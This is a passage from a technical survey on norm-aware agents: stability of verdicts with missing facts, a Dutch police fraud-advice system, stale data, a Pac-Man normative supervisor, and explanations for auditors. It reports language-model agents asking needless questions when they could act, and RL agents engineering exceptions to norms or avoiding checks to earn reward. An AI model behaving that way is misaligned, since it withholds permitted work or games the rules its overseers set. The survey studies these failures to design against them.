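(The table uses the proof conditions given earlier. The printed condition for permissions in *Stable Normative Explanations* appears to contain a misprint. It requires the defending rule to beat the rule that supports the permission, not the rule that attacks it. Taken literally, this would mean that a licence never gives a permission at all, because no rule beats c2.)

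Adding the ranking `c2 > c4` would make the claim about the licence true, but the resulting law would be odd. People without a licence are already forbidden to engage in credit activity, so the ban would matter mainly to those working under someone else's licence. *Stable Normative Explanations: From Argumentation to Deontic Logic* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter version of the example in which the ban outranks the licence. It concludes that a licence does not stably explain why credit activity is allowed, but that insolvency stably explains why it is not.

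Checking whether a verdict is stable is easy to do by hand for an example of seven rules, but in general it is much harder than deriving the verdict. The problem is coNP-complete, so one set of added facts that overturns a verdict is enough to refute its stability quickly, but no known method can confirm stability quickly in every case. Governatori and colleagues conclude that a system that questions a user to establish a legal status is not feasible in general without heuristics. By then the Dutch police had been running such a system, with a heuristic, for three years.

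### Which question should come next?

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud each year, many of them missing important facts. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes a system that extracts facts from a citizen's complaint, lets the citizen correct them and asks questions until its advice is stable. Suppose someone has waited three months for an order but hasn't mentioned paying for it. The system asks whether they paid. If they didn't, the rules exclude fraud whatever else comes to light, so the questions can stop. Otherwise, the system next asks about the shop.

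*Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) defines how to find a useful question. ASPIC+ is a formalism that chains rules into arguments, which can attack each other. The paper uses grounded semantics, a cautious way of judging these arguments. Grounded semantics first accepts the arguments that nothing defeats, then those whose attackers are all defeated by accepted arguments, and so on. If two arguments conflict and neither is stronger, it accepts neither unless another accepted argument settles the conflict.

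Their example concerns a suspicious web shop:

```
similar_url   => typosquatting
typosquatting => deception
too_cheap     => deception
trusted       => -deception
```

Typosquatting means using a misspelling of a well-known shop's address. If the only fact is `similar_url`, the first two rules support `deception`. Two discoveries could undo this conclusion. The fact `trusted` would create an unresolved conflict, and `-typosquatting` would break the chain of rules.

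Establishing `-trusted` removes the first danger. To remove the second, someone must either confirm `typosquatting` or find that the prices are unrealistically low, which is a separate argument for deception. The smallest additions that make `deception` stable are therefore {`-trusted`, `typosquatting`} and {`-trusted`, `too_cheap`}. An answer is relevant to a verdict if it belongs to at least one such smallest set.

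The same definition works for the care robot when its only fact is `requested`:

| Verdict | Smallest sets of answers that make it stable |
|---|---|
| permitted | {`-allergic`}, {`desensitised`} |
| forbidden | {`allergic`, `-desensitised`} |

Once the record contains `-allergic`, the question about desensitisation is no longer relevant, and the robot shouldn't ask it.

In the web-shop example, `-trusted` belongs to both smallest sets, so nobody can permanently establish deception without it. `too_cheap` belongs to only one of them, but ordinary relevance does not distinguish the two answers. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies strong relevance, which covers what must be settled however stability is reached. It does so for whole sets of arguments, whereas the police system deals with individual conclusions.

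### How hard is it to compute?

Much of the theory uses abstract argumentation, which represents the attacks between arguments but not their internal structure. Mailly and Rossit introduced stability to this setting in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020). Odekerken, Borg and Bex then determined the computational complexity of finding relevant information in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*. The table compares some of their results with those for ASPIC+. Every problem in the last two columns is complete for the class shown.

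| Setting | Does the verdict hold now? | Is it stable? | Is a given piece of information relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ rules, grounded semantics | polynomial time | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Abstract arguments, grounded semantics | polynomial time | coNP | NP |
| Abstract counterpart of answer sets, verdict in every set | coNP | coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| The same, and at least one set must exist | DP | Π₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |

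DP problems combine one NP question with one coNP question, and Π₂ᴾ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᴾ. The last row shows the computational complexity of guarding against programs without answer sets. To confirm stability, a test has to check that an answer set exists after every possible addition of facts.

The first two rows differ because each abstract argument can be present or absent independently of the others. An abstract framework may include the argument "the shop is trusted, so there is no deception" while leaving out the argument that the shop is trusted. With rules, one fact can add several arguments at once and exclude others. Odekerken and colleagues show that the abstract notions of stability and relevance therefore cannot simply replace those for rules.

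### The police system in practice

These problems are manageable for the police rules because there are only 43 rules and 15 questions. If a citizen could answer each question yes or no or leave it open, there would be 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible records. Consistency conditions reduce this to 5,443,200 by ruling out, for example, a citizen who never ordered a package but received a fake proof of delivery.

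The system uses a fast but inexact test of stability. Odekerken ran it on 160,000 randomly generated records, and it took 1.7 milliseconds on average. The test misses some stable verdicts, but it never classifies an unstable verdict as stable. Its errors can therefore lead to unnecessary questions but not to premature advice, which is also the better kind of error for a care robot.

Odekerken and colleagues later built an exact test using answer set programming. They compared the two on 351 records made by drawing random answers to the police questions:

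- The inexact test misclassified 69 of 1,689 verdicts, about 4 per cent.
- The exact test took no more than about 0.1 seconds on any of these records.
- On artificial problems with 5,000 statements and no ranking of the rules, the exact test took one second on average and the inexact one 82 seconds.

Rankings make the exact test much slower. With ranked rules, it solved only 25 of the 75 largest artificial problems within the limits on time and memory. Deciding relevance is even harder. On the police rules without rankings, the exact method took 0.2 seconds on average to decide whether one answer was relevant. On artificial problems with 150 statements, it finished within ten minutes in only 13 of 75 cases. Complexity is therefore a real obstacle for large sets of rules, but it did not prevent a useful system with 15 questions.

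People used the system more than 300,000 times between its launch in September 2019 and Odekerken's thesis. Its advice agreed with the decisions of police analysts in around 85 per cent of submitted complaints. One reason for disagreement is that analysts decide later and may know more, for instance because the police have since classified the shop as fraudulent. Presumably, advice that is stable whatever else the citizen answers can still change when the police learn something from another source.

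Odekerken applies the same ideas to decisions by precedent. No legal rule defines a fraudulent web shop, so a second police system classifies a suspicious shop as fraudulent if its features are at least as bad as those of a shop that analysts have already judged fraudulent. In one example, a shop looks honest because its company and tax numbers are valid. The system's output also shows that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, and that an analyst can check where they go by making one.

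### Tools and language models in 2026

A user can also look for reversals by hand. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool for exploring legal cases and other scenarios as arguments. Before the user switches a fact or assumption on or off, the tool shows which conclusions would change. This is a quick way to find a fact that changes a conclusion, but trying one fact at a time can miss a reversal that needs two. In the credit example, neither `O(pay)` nor `-pay` alone affects the licence holder's explicit permission, but together they remove it.

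Language-model agents face a similar choice between acting and asking. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose correctly when a user's preferences or aims are incomplete. The agent should act if some action is acceptable however the gaps are filled. For instance, a user choosing a flat need not say whether price or location matters more if the same flat is best either way. The agent should ask if every way of filling the gaps allows an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable in all of them. If the requirements cannot all be met, it should propose relaxing one.

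Most of the models' errors were asking a question or proposing a change when they could already act. The main test had 4,320 tasks, and acting was correct in half of them. GPT-6-Astra got about 14 per cent of that half wrong, but less than 1 per cent of the tasks that called for a question or a change. For Claude-5-Sonnet, the figures were about 22 and 4 per cent.

Much of this seems to depend on the instructions. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used 540 pairs of similar tasks, with only one task in each pair requiring a question or a change. GPT-6-Astra decided both tasks correctly in 77 per cent of the pairs, and in 98 per cent when the prompt spelled out what an answer must contain.

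Their criterion for acting is close to stability but not identical. Consider a program that permits a drug for smokers and for non-smokers:

```
permitted :- requested, smoker.
permitted :- requested, -smoker.
```

If nobody has recorded whether the patient smokes, neither rule applies and the program does not derive a permission, even though either answer would produce one. An agent following the criterion of Li and colleagues would give the drug without asking, because the action is acceptable in both cases. This is clearly better here than waiting for a stable permission, which would require the agent to ask whether the patient smokes when the answer makes no difference.

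The criterion is less helpful to the rescuers at the mine, because no single action is best for every place the miners might be. By this criterion, the rescuers should ask where the miners are, but nobody can answer.

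## How should an agent act when its facts may be stale or missing?

A patient asks the care robot for the drug. The record contains only `requested`, and the allergy field is empty. The robot can give the drug, withhold it or look for more information, and its choice depends largely on how its rules are written.

### Three designs for an empty record

```
% Permissive: permit unless forbidden
forbidden :- allergic, not desensitised.
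permitted :- requested, not forbidden.

% Cautious: permit only on established safety
permitted :- requested, -allergic.
permitted :- requested, desensitised.

% Closed: forbid unless permitted
permitted  :- requested, -allergic.
permitted  :- requested, desensitised.
forbidden  :- requested, not permitted.
must_alert :- forbidden.
```

| Design | Verdict with only `requested` | Error it risks | Waiting |
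|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | permitted | an allergic patient gets the drug | none |
| Cautious | none | a patient who could safely take the drug goes without | until someone happens to complete the record |
| Closed | forbidden, must alert | a patient who could safely take the drug goes without | until a nurse answers the alert |

The cautious and closed programs permit the drug for the same patients, but they differ when they can't permit it. The cautious program derives nothing, so nobody learns of the problem, while the closed program derives a prohibition and calls a nurse. That prohibition depends on a missing fact, so adding `-allergic` withdraws it.

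The closed program has a drawback of its own. It derives the same `forbidden` for a patient with a known allergy and for a patient whom nobody has asked. One more rule separates the two cases:

```
must_check :- requested, not permitted, not allergic.
```

How long the robot should wait for an answer depends on how the harm of a wrong dose compares with the harm of delay. Suppose, as before, that 10 per cent of patients are allergic and 2 per cent are desensitised, independently of each other. An unchecked dose then harms 9.8 per cent of patients. If one harmful dose is as bad as 1,000 minutes of untreated pain, giving the drug unchecked does as much harm per patient, on average, as 98 minutes of untreated pain. A reliable check is worth making if it takes less time than that. But if the drug treats a heart attack and each minute of delay is 100 times as bad, the limit falls to about one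 minute. A hospital could therefore use the cautious rules on an ordinary day and add a permissive rule that applies only in an emergency.

### When the policy itself is silent

The language that Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, designed for agents in changing environments has terms for two of these attitudes. A policy in this language can state that an action is permitted under some condition, or that it is not permitted. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) gives the definitions:

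- An action is strongly compliant if `permitted` follows from the policy in the current state.
- An action is weakly compliant if `-permitted` does not follow.

By these definitions, a strongly compliant action is also weakly compliant whenever the policy is consistent. *APIA* (2021), which describes an architecture for agents that follow such policies, uses "weakly compliant" only for actions on which the policy is unclear. Obligations have no such middle category, because an agent either complies with an obligation or doesn't.

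If the robot treats the patient's record as the current state, giving the drug is only weakly compliant under the cautious rules but strongly compliant under the permissive ones, even though nobody has checked for an allergy. Strong compliance therefore guarantees only that the policy permits the action, and that permission may rest on a default.

In the action languages that describe the agent's environment, however, each state specifies whether every fact is true. The patient is either allergic or not, even if nobody knows which. A robot with an empty allergy field doesn't know which state it is in, and the definitions don't cover this uncertainty. A careful designer could require that giving the drug be strongly compliant in every state consistent with the record. With only `requested` on record, the permissive rules fail this test, as they failed the test for a stable permission.

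Weak compliance also covers both actions the policy never mentions and actions on which it conflicts, though these call for different responses. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) explains that a policy is "categorical" if it has exactly one answer set in every state. If a policy is not categorical, one answer set may contain `permitted` and another `-permitted`. Neither is then a sceptical conclusion, so the action counts as weakly compliant. An agent that acts whenever its action is weakly compliant would therefore act even when such a conflict is unresolved.

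*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), a later paper that uses this language, lets an agent violate a policy but adds a penalty for each violation. For the care robot, a small penalty for an unchecked dose and a large one for leaving a heart attack untreated would have much the same effect as the emergency rule.

### Looking before acting

An agent with a duty to check its facts needs a way to do so. The situation calculus is a logic for describing how actions change the world, and Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended it to cover knowledge. For each situation, their version specifies which situations the agent considers possible, and the agent knows whatever holds in all of them. A sensing action leaves the world unchanged but rules out the possibilities that are inconsistent with the reading.

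Researchers at the University of New South Wales and Macquarie University applied this epistemic situation calculus to machine ethics and implemented it in answer set programming. In their example, a self-driving car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can drive on, which kills that person, or swerve into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car hasn't detected them. A program that treated undetected people as absent would swerve into them. The car can also sense the side road before choosing.

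They describe two ways of judging consequences, either by the final outcome alone or by every sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They also describe a duty-based version, in which the agent must follow the duties it knows. Under this version, a car that never checks the side road knows of no duty to the people on it, so the program also needs a duty to check.

Sensing must also come at the right time. The medical program by Dennis and Perea del Olmo cannot require the doctor to ask for consent before examining the patient. They considered making consent a condition of the duty to examine, but the program would then need a separate rule to make the doctor ask. They found that this approach misses the medical reasoning, in which the need for an examination creates the duty to seek consent.

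### Facts that go out of date

Strong negation protects against missing facts but not stale ones. Ben tested negative for the allergy on Monday, but that day's dose then made him allergic. If his record contains `-allergic` without a date, the cautious program would permit another dose on Tuesday or even a year later. Adding dates does not solve this if the program also carries old facts forward, because the rule for doing so contains "not", so Tuesday's `-allergic` means only that nobody has reported a change since Monday.

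The standard epistemic situation calculus doesn't have this problem, because its agent knows of every action that occurs. A robot on a ward may not, because other people act when it isn't there.

One remedy is to let facts expire. This rule makes a negative test count for the day of the test and the two days after it:

```
-allergic(T) :- clear_test(S), day(T), S <= T, T <= S+2,
                not allergic(T).
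```

On the fourth day, the cautious program can no longer derive the permission, although nobody has entered anything new about the patient. The right time limit depends on how soon the fact is likely to become false. If a fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming false each day, it will be wrong after 30 days in about 3 per cent of cases. A time limit alone can be inadequate, as in Ben's case, where the test was out of date within hours because the dose could cause the allergy. A better rule would also treat the test as expired whenever the patient receives a dose.

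Rechecking helps with changes that come sooner. Suppose the robot reads the record at 9:00, prepares the drug and reaches the bed at 9:20. If a nurse enters `allergic` at 9:10, the robot will miss it unless it reads the record again before the patient swallows the pill. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Software can close it for data by locking the record until the action is complete, but here a lock would only stop the nurse from entering the allergy, and the patient would still be allergic.

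A robot can't take back a pill once the patient has swallowed it, but it can stop an hour-long infusion if the permission lapses midway. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini proposes checks that an agent runs on itself while operating, either when needed or at a chosen frequency. A designer specifies the events that trigger a check, the property that should hold over some interval, and optionally a countermeasure if it fails. For the infusion, the robot could test every minute whether `permitted` still holds, and close the valve and call a nurse if it does not.

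Access-control policies for computers can contain similar checks. Becker (2009) describes a policy language that can place conditions before, between and after the steps of an action. If an action changes several pieces of data, the system makes all the changes or none, but a hospital can't undo half an infusion. Stopping may even be the worst choice, as it would be for a bus already on the railway tracks. The program therefore needs a separate rule for what to do when a permission lapses.

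### A supervisor that recomputes the norms at every move

Repeated checking is practical only if the program can derive its verdicts quickly. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested this in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the arcade game Pac-Man. Their agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and coming to prefer those that earn reward. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze. Two ghosts can kill it, but after it eats a "power pellet" they become scared for a while and it can eat them for extra points. The researchers added a norm against eating ghosts.

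Before each move, a supervisor turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and gives them to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. The main rules look roughly like this:

```
vegan:                              =>O -eat
north: scared, ghost_north, O(-eat) =>O -move_north
```

When a ghost becomes scared, the new fact `scared` can turn a permitted move into a forbidden one. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the move with the highest expected reward from those left, which are weakly permitted. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each move by the rules that move would apply and defeat, and offers the one with the best score.

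In a first test of 100 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none under supervision. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, then ran 1,000 games with each set of norms, using an agent with more training:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
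| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 |
| Also avoid the regions around them | 0% | −175 | 0.00 |

The norm against eating ghosts cut ghost-eating by about 98 per cent and hardly affected the number of wins. The prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds, and at most 97, on theories that rarely had more than 50 rules. So for a small set of norms, deriving everything afresh at each step takes little time.

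The last two rows show that too much caution can make Pac-Man lose. Without power pellets the ghosts never become scared, so Pac-Man can't eat them. Pac-Man doesn't need these pellets to win, yet it lost most of its games when it had to avoid them. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. Ghosts can trap Pac-Man beside a pellet it isn't allowed to eat, and the learned strategy doesn't account for the supervisor. When the supervisor removes the best move, the next best may be to stand still, and Pac-Man may then keep doing so until a ghost catches it. In the last row, the forbidden regions also contained ordinary food, so winning was impossible.

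Most of the remaining violations happened in corridors, with a scared ghost on either side of Pac-Man. The supervisor had correct facts, but every move could lead to eating a ghost. The mistake came several moves earlier, and the supervisor checks only the next move. An agent therefore has to check early enough that it still has an acceptable option.

Another violation came from a fact that changed between the check and the act. Pac-Man and an ordinary ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same time. The supervisor had permitted the move because the ghost wasn't scared, but the game made the ghost scared before working out who ate whom. The researchers added a norm to keep Pac-Man away from power pellets when a ghost was near. In a test of 100 games where only blue ghosts were off limits, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to zero. This is weak evidence that the norm helped, since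 the better-trained agent ate practically no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without it.

Later work applied the norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used the supervisor's conclusions to decide when to punish the agent as it learned. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) trained neural networks with a penalty for each violation. In a smaller maze, where ghosts are harder to avoid, these agents broke the norm against eating ghosts 0.005 to 0.009 times per game, versus about 3.7 for agents trained without norms. Two rival methods that plan with answer set programming had 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game.

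These agents break the norm less often than the supervised ones, but their norms are fixed when training ends. A programmer can give the supervisor a new rule, and it applies from the next move. The neural networks would need more training, and training took 2.5 to 20 million steps for each set of norms.

The training also assumes correct facts about each state of the game. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a faulty detector could cause missed or undeserved punishments. They saw a related problem when agents learned from images of the screen. In a version where Pac-Man could eat ghosts of only one colour, violations rose from 0.05 to 0.10 per game, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to tell apart.

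### Facts on other computers

In Pac-Man, the supervisor sees the whole maze, but a hospital may keep allergy tests in the laboratory's computer, prescriptions in the pharmacy's and requests on the ward. Messages between them can arrive late and in any order. According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), such a system can always reach the same final answer without coordination, meaning without its computers waiting for one another, exactly when the answer depends monotonically on the facts, so that new facts never overturn earlier conclusions. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche soon proved a version of it.

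The care robot's programs show why. Under the cautious rules, the ward's computer can permit the drug as soon as it receives `requested` and `-allergic`, since no later message can remove the permission unless it contradicts one of them. Under the permissive rules, it must first confirm that no other computer holds the fact `allergic`. If the laboratory has sent nothing, it may have nothing to report or its message may be late, so the ward's computer has to ask and wait for a reply. If the laboratory's computer is down, the ward's computer must keep waiting or risk permitting the drug for an allergic patient.

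The theorem concerns a program's answers, not the way its rules are written. Suppose the drug program had no rule about desensitisation. The duty to alert would then depend on `allergic` through two negations, but it would hold exactly when the patient was allergic and had asked for the drug. The ward could therefore raise the alert without waiting, though it would still have to wait before relying on the permission.

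Consistent answers can still be wrong. If every computer receives the same outdated fact `-allergic`, they will all permit the drug. The theorem also assumes that facts only accumulate, but revoking someone's access replaces an old fact.

Google's Zanzibar, which Ruoming Pang and colleagues described in 2019, has to handle such changes. It stores lists of who may see what in services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, and keeps copies around the world. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, and Charlie then adds new text. If a server checks a stale copy of the list, which still includes Bob, he can read text that Charlie wrote after Bob lost access.

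When someone changes a document, the service obtains a token containing a timestamp and stores it with the new version. Before the service shows that version to anyone, Zanzibar must check an access list at least as recent as the token. This avoids the delay of always consulting the newest list worldwide. Bob might briefly still see the old text, which he could have read anyway, but not the new text.

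The care robot could borrow this idea. Each order for a dose could carry the version number of the record that the doctor consulted, and the robot would refuse to act on an older copy. The robot would still have to recheck the record at the bedside, because this check would miss an allergy entered after the order.

### Permissions gained by withholding facts

Facts can also be missing because someone hides them. Suppose the permissive program also contains the rule `forbidden :- dose_given_today`. A patient who has already had a dose on another ward can get a second one by not mentioning the first. Security researchers call this attribute hiding.

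Hiding a fact doesn't work against every policy. In an example from Moura's *Characterising Access Control Conflicts*, a user may download a file after showing a valid credential. The program has one answer set in which the user shows the credential and gets access, and another in which the user withholds it and gets nothing. Hiding a fact can't help here, because none of the rules for granting access contains "not". But Moura argues that policies need exceptions, and exceptions make them nonmonotonic. Letting a denial override a permission is a popular way to settle conflicts in such policies, but it doesn't protect against hiding, because without the hidden fact the program derives no denial.

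A better defence is to ensure that adding a fact the requester controls can never remove a permission, so that leaving it out can never create one. To guarantee this monotonicity, every path from such a fact to `permitted` should contain an even number of negations. The care robot can therefore let patients supply `requested` and `desensitised`, but it needs another source for `allergic` and `dose_given_today`.

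Patients who want the drug may also lie, for example by claiming to be `desensitised` when they aren't. A doctor's signature can guard against a false claim, but it can't show that the patient has disclosed everything. To check for omissions, the robot has to consult the pharmacy's records or require a statement from the pharmacy that the patient has had no dose today. Such a statement is a strongly negated fact from a trusted source, and like other such facts, it needs an expiry time.

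An agent can also gain a permission by bringing about an exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during Covid-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In one version of Pac-Man, the agent may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to walk up to an orange one.

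In the supervisor experiments, one set of norms created a similar incentive by allowing Pac-Man to eat ghosts freely after its first violation. It ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the plain ban, and violations rose from 43 to 55. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra reward led the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but the 12 additional violations could be due to chance.

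Alcaraz proposes training agents to avoid relying on exceptions to norms that they caused themselves. An agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises departures from norms under exceptions it caused, and only then maximises reward. The agent may therefore drive on the pavement if a fallen tree blocks the road, but it has a reason not to block the road itself.

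This method applies to exceptions that the agent triggers, not to facts that it declines to look for. A permissive robot that earns reward for each dose it gives has a reason never to open the allergy file. It triggers no exception by leaving the file closed, and its program derives no prohibition. The designer can remove this incentive by making the check a condition of the permission:

```
permitted :- requested, file_read, not forbidden.
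```

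## How can a reversed verdict be explained to an auditor?

The care robot gave Ana the drug on Monday but withheld it on Thursday. An auditor who wants to know why might start with the robot's log, which lists the facts the program had for each decision.

| Day | Facts in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | `requested` | permitted |
| Thursday | `requested`, `allergic` | forbidden |

An auditor can understand Thursday's verdict well enough from the log, because it records Ana's allergy. Monday's verdict is harder to explain, because the only fact logged for it is Ana's request, and she made the same request on Thursday. Monday's permission also depended on the absence of `allergic`, and an ordinary log doesn't record missing facts. Logging every missing fact about Ana wouldn't help, because the list would be endless and the auditor needs only the few on which the verdict depended.

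### Following a permission down to an empty field

*Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and El-Khatib, 2008) proposes graphs that explain why a statement is false as well as why one is true. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) shows how to produce similar explanations with s(CASP), which works backwards from a query, as Prolog does, but follows the answer set semantics.

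Before it runs a program, s(CASP) generates "dual" rules, which define when a statement fails. The care robot's prohibition can fail in two ways:

```
not forbidden :- not allergic.
not forbidden :- allergic, desensitised.
```

In Prolog, the search for a prohibition simply fails and leaves nothing to display. With dual rules, the failure has a proof of its own, and s(CASP) can print it. In roughly the system's standard wording, the justification tree for Monday's permission is:

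```
permitted holds, because
    requested holds, and
    there is no evidence that forbidden holds, because
        there is no evidence that allergic holds.
```

The last line of the tree shows that no allergy was recorded, a fact missing from the log. If someone later enters both `allergic` and `desensitised`, the program permits the drug again, but the explanation is different because the tree now ends with those two facts.

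Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP) on a program that advises doctors on chronic heart failure, using rules from about 80 pages of guidelines. For one patient, the program recommends ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. The tree lists the stage of the disease and a measurement of heart function as reasons. It also shows that the program found no evidence of pregnancy, a planned pregnancy, or a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling). A doctor who knows that the patient is pregnant can see that this fact is missing from the program's data.

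Producing the tree added at most 15 per cent to a running time of about a third of a second. Arias and colleagues also tried xclingo, a tool for ordinary answer set solvers, but it left out the absences. It also took almost two minutes, because the program has 1,024 answer sets, which differ in treatments irrelevant to the question.

An auditor using s(CASP) can still overlook which steps rest on missing evidence. Its shorter displays omit the "not" steps unless the user asks for them. Programmers can also replace the standard wording with their own. In one example from Arias and colleagues, "there is no evidence that 'home' holds" becomes "Bob does not stay at home". This is harmless when the question is whether Bob goes to the opera, but a hospital that replaced "there is no evidence that the patient is allergic" with "the patient is not allergic" would present negation as failure as if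 it were strong negation.

A tree can also make a verdict look easier to overturn than it is. If a patient is desensitised and has no recorded allergy, the tree ends with the missing allergy and omits desensitisation. An auditor might conclude that an allergy would have changed the verdict, although the permission would still hold. The simplest check is to add `allergic` and run the program again.

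### Explaining a whole answer set

Most answer set solvers compute complete answer sets without producing a tree of reasons. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presents xASP2, a tool that reconstructs the reasons afterwards. The user supplies a program, one of its answer sets and a statement to explain. The tool first finds the statements that are false under the well-founded semantics. It then looks for the smallest set of further statements that it must assume false in order to derive the answer set step by step. It produces a graph that links each conclusion to its reasons.

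These assumptions matter when a program offers a choice. In the earlier program with `cross :- not wait` and `wait :- not cross`, the graph for `cross` ends with the assumption that `wait` is false, so an auditor can see that the rules alone did not decide between crossing and waiting.

The care robot's program offers no choice, so xASP2 needs no assumptions. Its graph ends at any statement that is false under the well-founded semantics, and on Monday `forbidden` is such a statement. The graph therefore links `permitted` to the request and to the absence of a prohibition, but doesn't continue to the missing allergy. This makes the s(CASP) tree more useful for this verdict.

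On larger programs, xASP2 can greatly reduce what a person has to read. Alviano and colleagues tried it on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which had two answer sets although its developers expected one. The tool took about 15 seconds to explain an unexpected conclusion, and its explanation graph involved 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts.

Programs with weak constraints are still hard to explain with existing tools. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) compares eight tools, of which only one, a debugger, supports weak constraints. No method directly explains why an answer set has the lowest penalty. An auditor can get at this indirectly by adding a constraint that requires a lower penalty, then asking why the program no longer has an answer set.

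A program without an answer set has no verdict to trace, so the auditor needs to know which statements conflict. In the earlier conflict between an allergy and a doctor's order, if the request and the two rules that generate the options stay fixed, the smallest conflicting set contains the allergy, the order and the two constraints. Removing any one of these four statements restores an answer set. Debuggers can find such sets, but Eiter and colleagues write in their survey that it is unclear how to present them to non-experts.

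There is little evidence about how readers understand these explanations. The survey cites one recent result, from Saribatur and colleagues, that grouping details helped people understand an explanation and leaving details out reduced the mental effort. In an audit, leaving details out is risky if the missing allergy is one of them.

### Why forbidden rather than permitted?

A tree explains one verdict, but a reversal involves two. *Why this and not that?* (2025) studies questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?", which people often ask when they do not get the outcome they expected. To answer such a question about a reversal, an auditor can compare the two sets of facts and look for the smallest difference that accounts for the change.

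Suppose another patient's record has gained four entries since Monday: `allergic`, `fever`, `chemotherapy` and `moved_ward`. The program also contains the earlier rule `forbidden :- fever, chemotherapy`. Adding `allergic` to Monday's facts is enough to forbid the drug, and so is adding `fever` and `chemotherapy` together. The reversal therefore has two minimal explanations, neither of which includes `moved_ward`.

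It is not enough to try each set of new entries on its own, because another new entry may cancel its effect. If the record had also gained `desensitised`, then `allergic` alone would still turn Monday's permission into a prohibition. But in the actual record, desensitisation cancels the effect of the allergy, and the drug is forbidden only because of the fever and chemotherapy. A sound test needs one more condition. Let F be the old facts and D the new ones. A set E of new facts accounts for the new verdict v if

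v follows from the rules and F ∪ E′ for every E′ such that E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D.

The auditor then looks for sets E from which nothing can be removed. This is the test for a stable verdict, applied only to the facts that actually arrived.

The auditor may also ask what would restore the permission. Ana's record on Thursday contains `requested` and `allergic`, and either of two single changes would be enough:

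| Change to the record | New verdict | When the change is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `allergic` | permitted | the entry was wrong |
| Add `desensitised` | permitted | Ana has had the treatment |

Both changes are minimal, so size alone gives no reason to prefer one. But deleting the record of an allergy Ana really has would restore the permission and might kill her. A list of minimal changes shows what would alter the program's output, not what anyone should do.

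For the patient with four new entries, two changes are needed before the drug is permitted again. One must deal with the allergy, in either of the two ways above, and the other must remove `fever` or `chemotherapy`, so there are four possible pairs. An auditor told only that the allergy caused the reversal would be surprised to find the drug still forbidden after someone corrected the allergy entry.

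*Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* (Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch, 2023) formalises such questions, and *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* (Mallinger, 2025) presents a tool that answers them. The user names the actual conclusion and the expected one, marks the rules that must stay, and lists facts that the tool may assume. The tool searches for an alternative program that produces the expected conclusion while keeping as much of the original as possible. It then compares the rules behind the two conclusions and leaves out those they share. For example, an explanation of why a program classified a bird as a crow rather than a magpie would not mention feathers, because both birds have them.

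For Ana, the tool's answer depends on which changes the user allows. If the user keeps the rules and the request fixed and lets the tool add `desensitised`, the tool proposes only that addition, because adding it keeps every line of the original program and removing `allergic` would not. If the user does not list `desensitised`, the tool can only propose removing `allergic`. An auditor who wants both answers has to run the tool twice, once with `desensitised` listed and once without it.

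This method also needs more computation than ordinary solving. The usual grounders discard rules that cannot apply to the current facts, but the alternative program may need one of those rules. Mallinger's grounder therefore fills in each rule with every combination of names, so with 100 names, a rule with three variables becomes a million rules. Mallinger reports that the tool performs well on small and medium-sized problems, and illustrates its interface with two case studies rather than tests with users.

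### Explaining a norm from a fixed knowledge base

The framework from Ciabattoni and colleagues deals specifically with explaining obligations and permissions. Given a knowledge base K of norms and facts, it defines three kinds of explanation.

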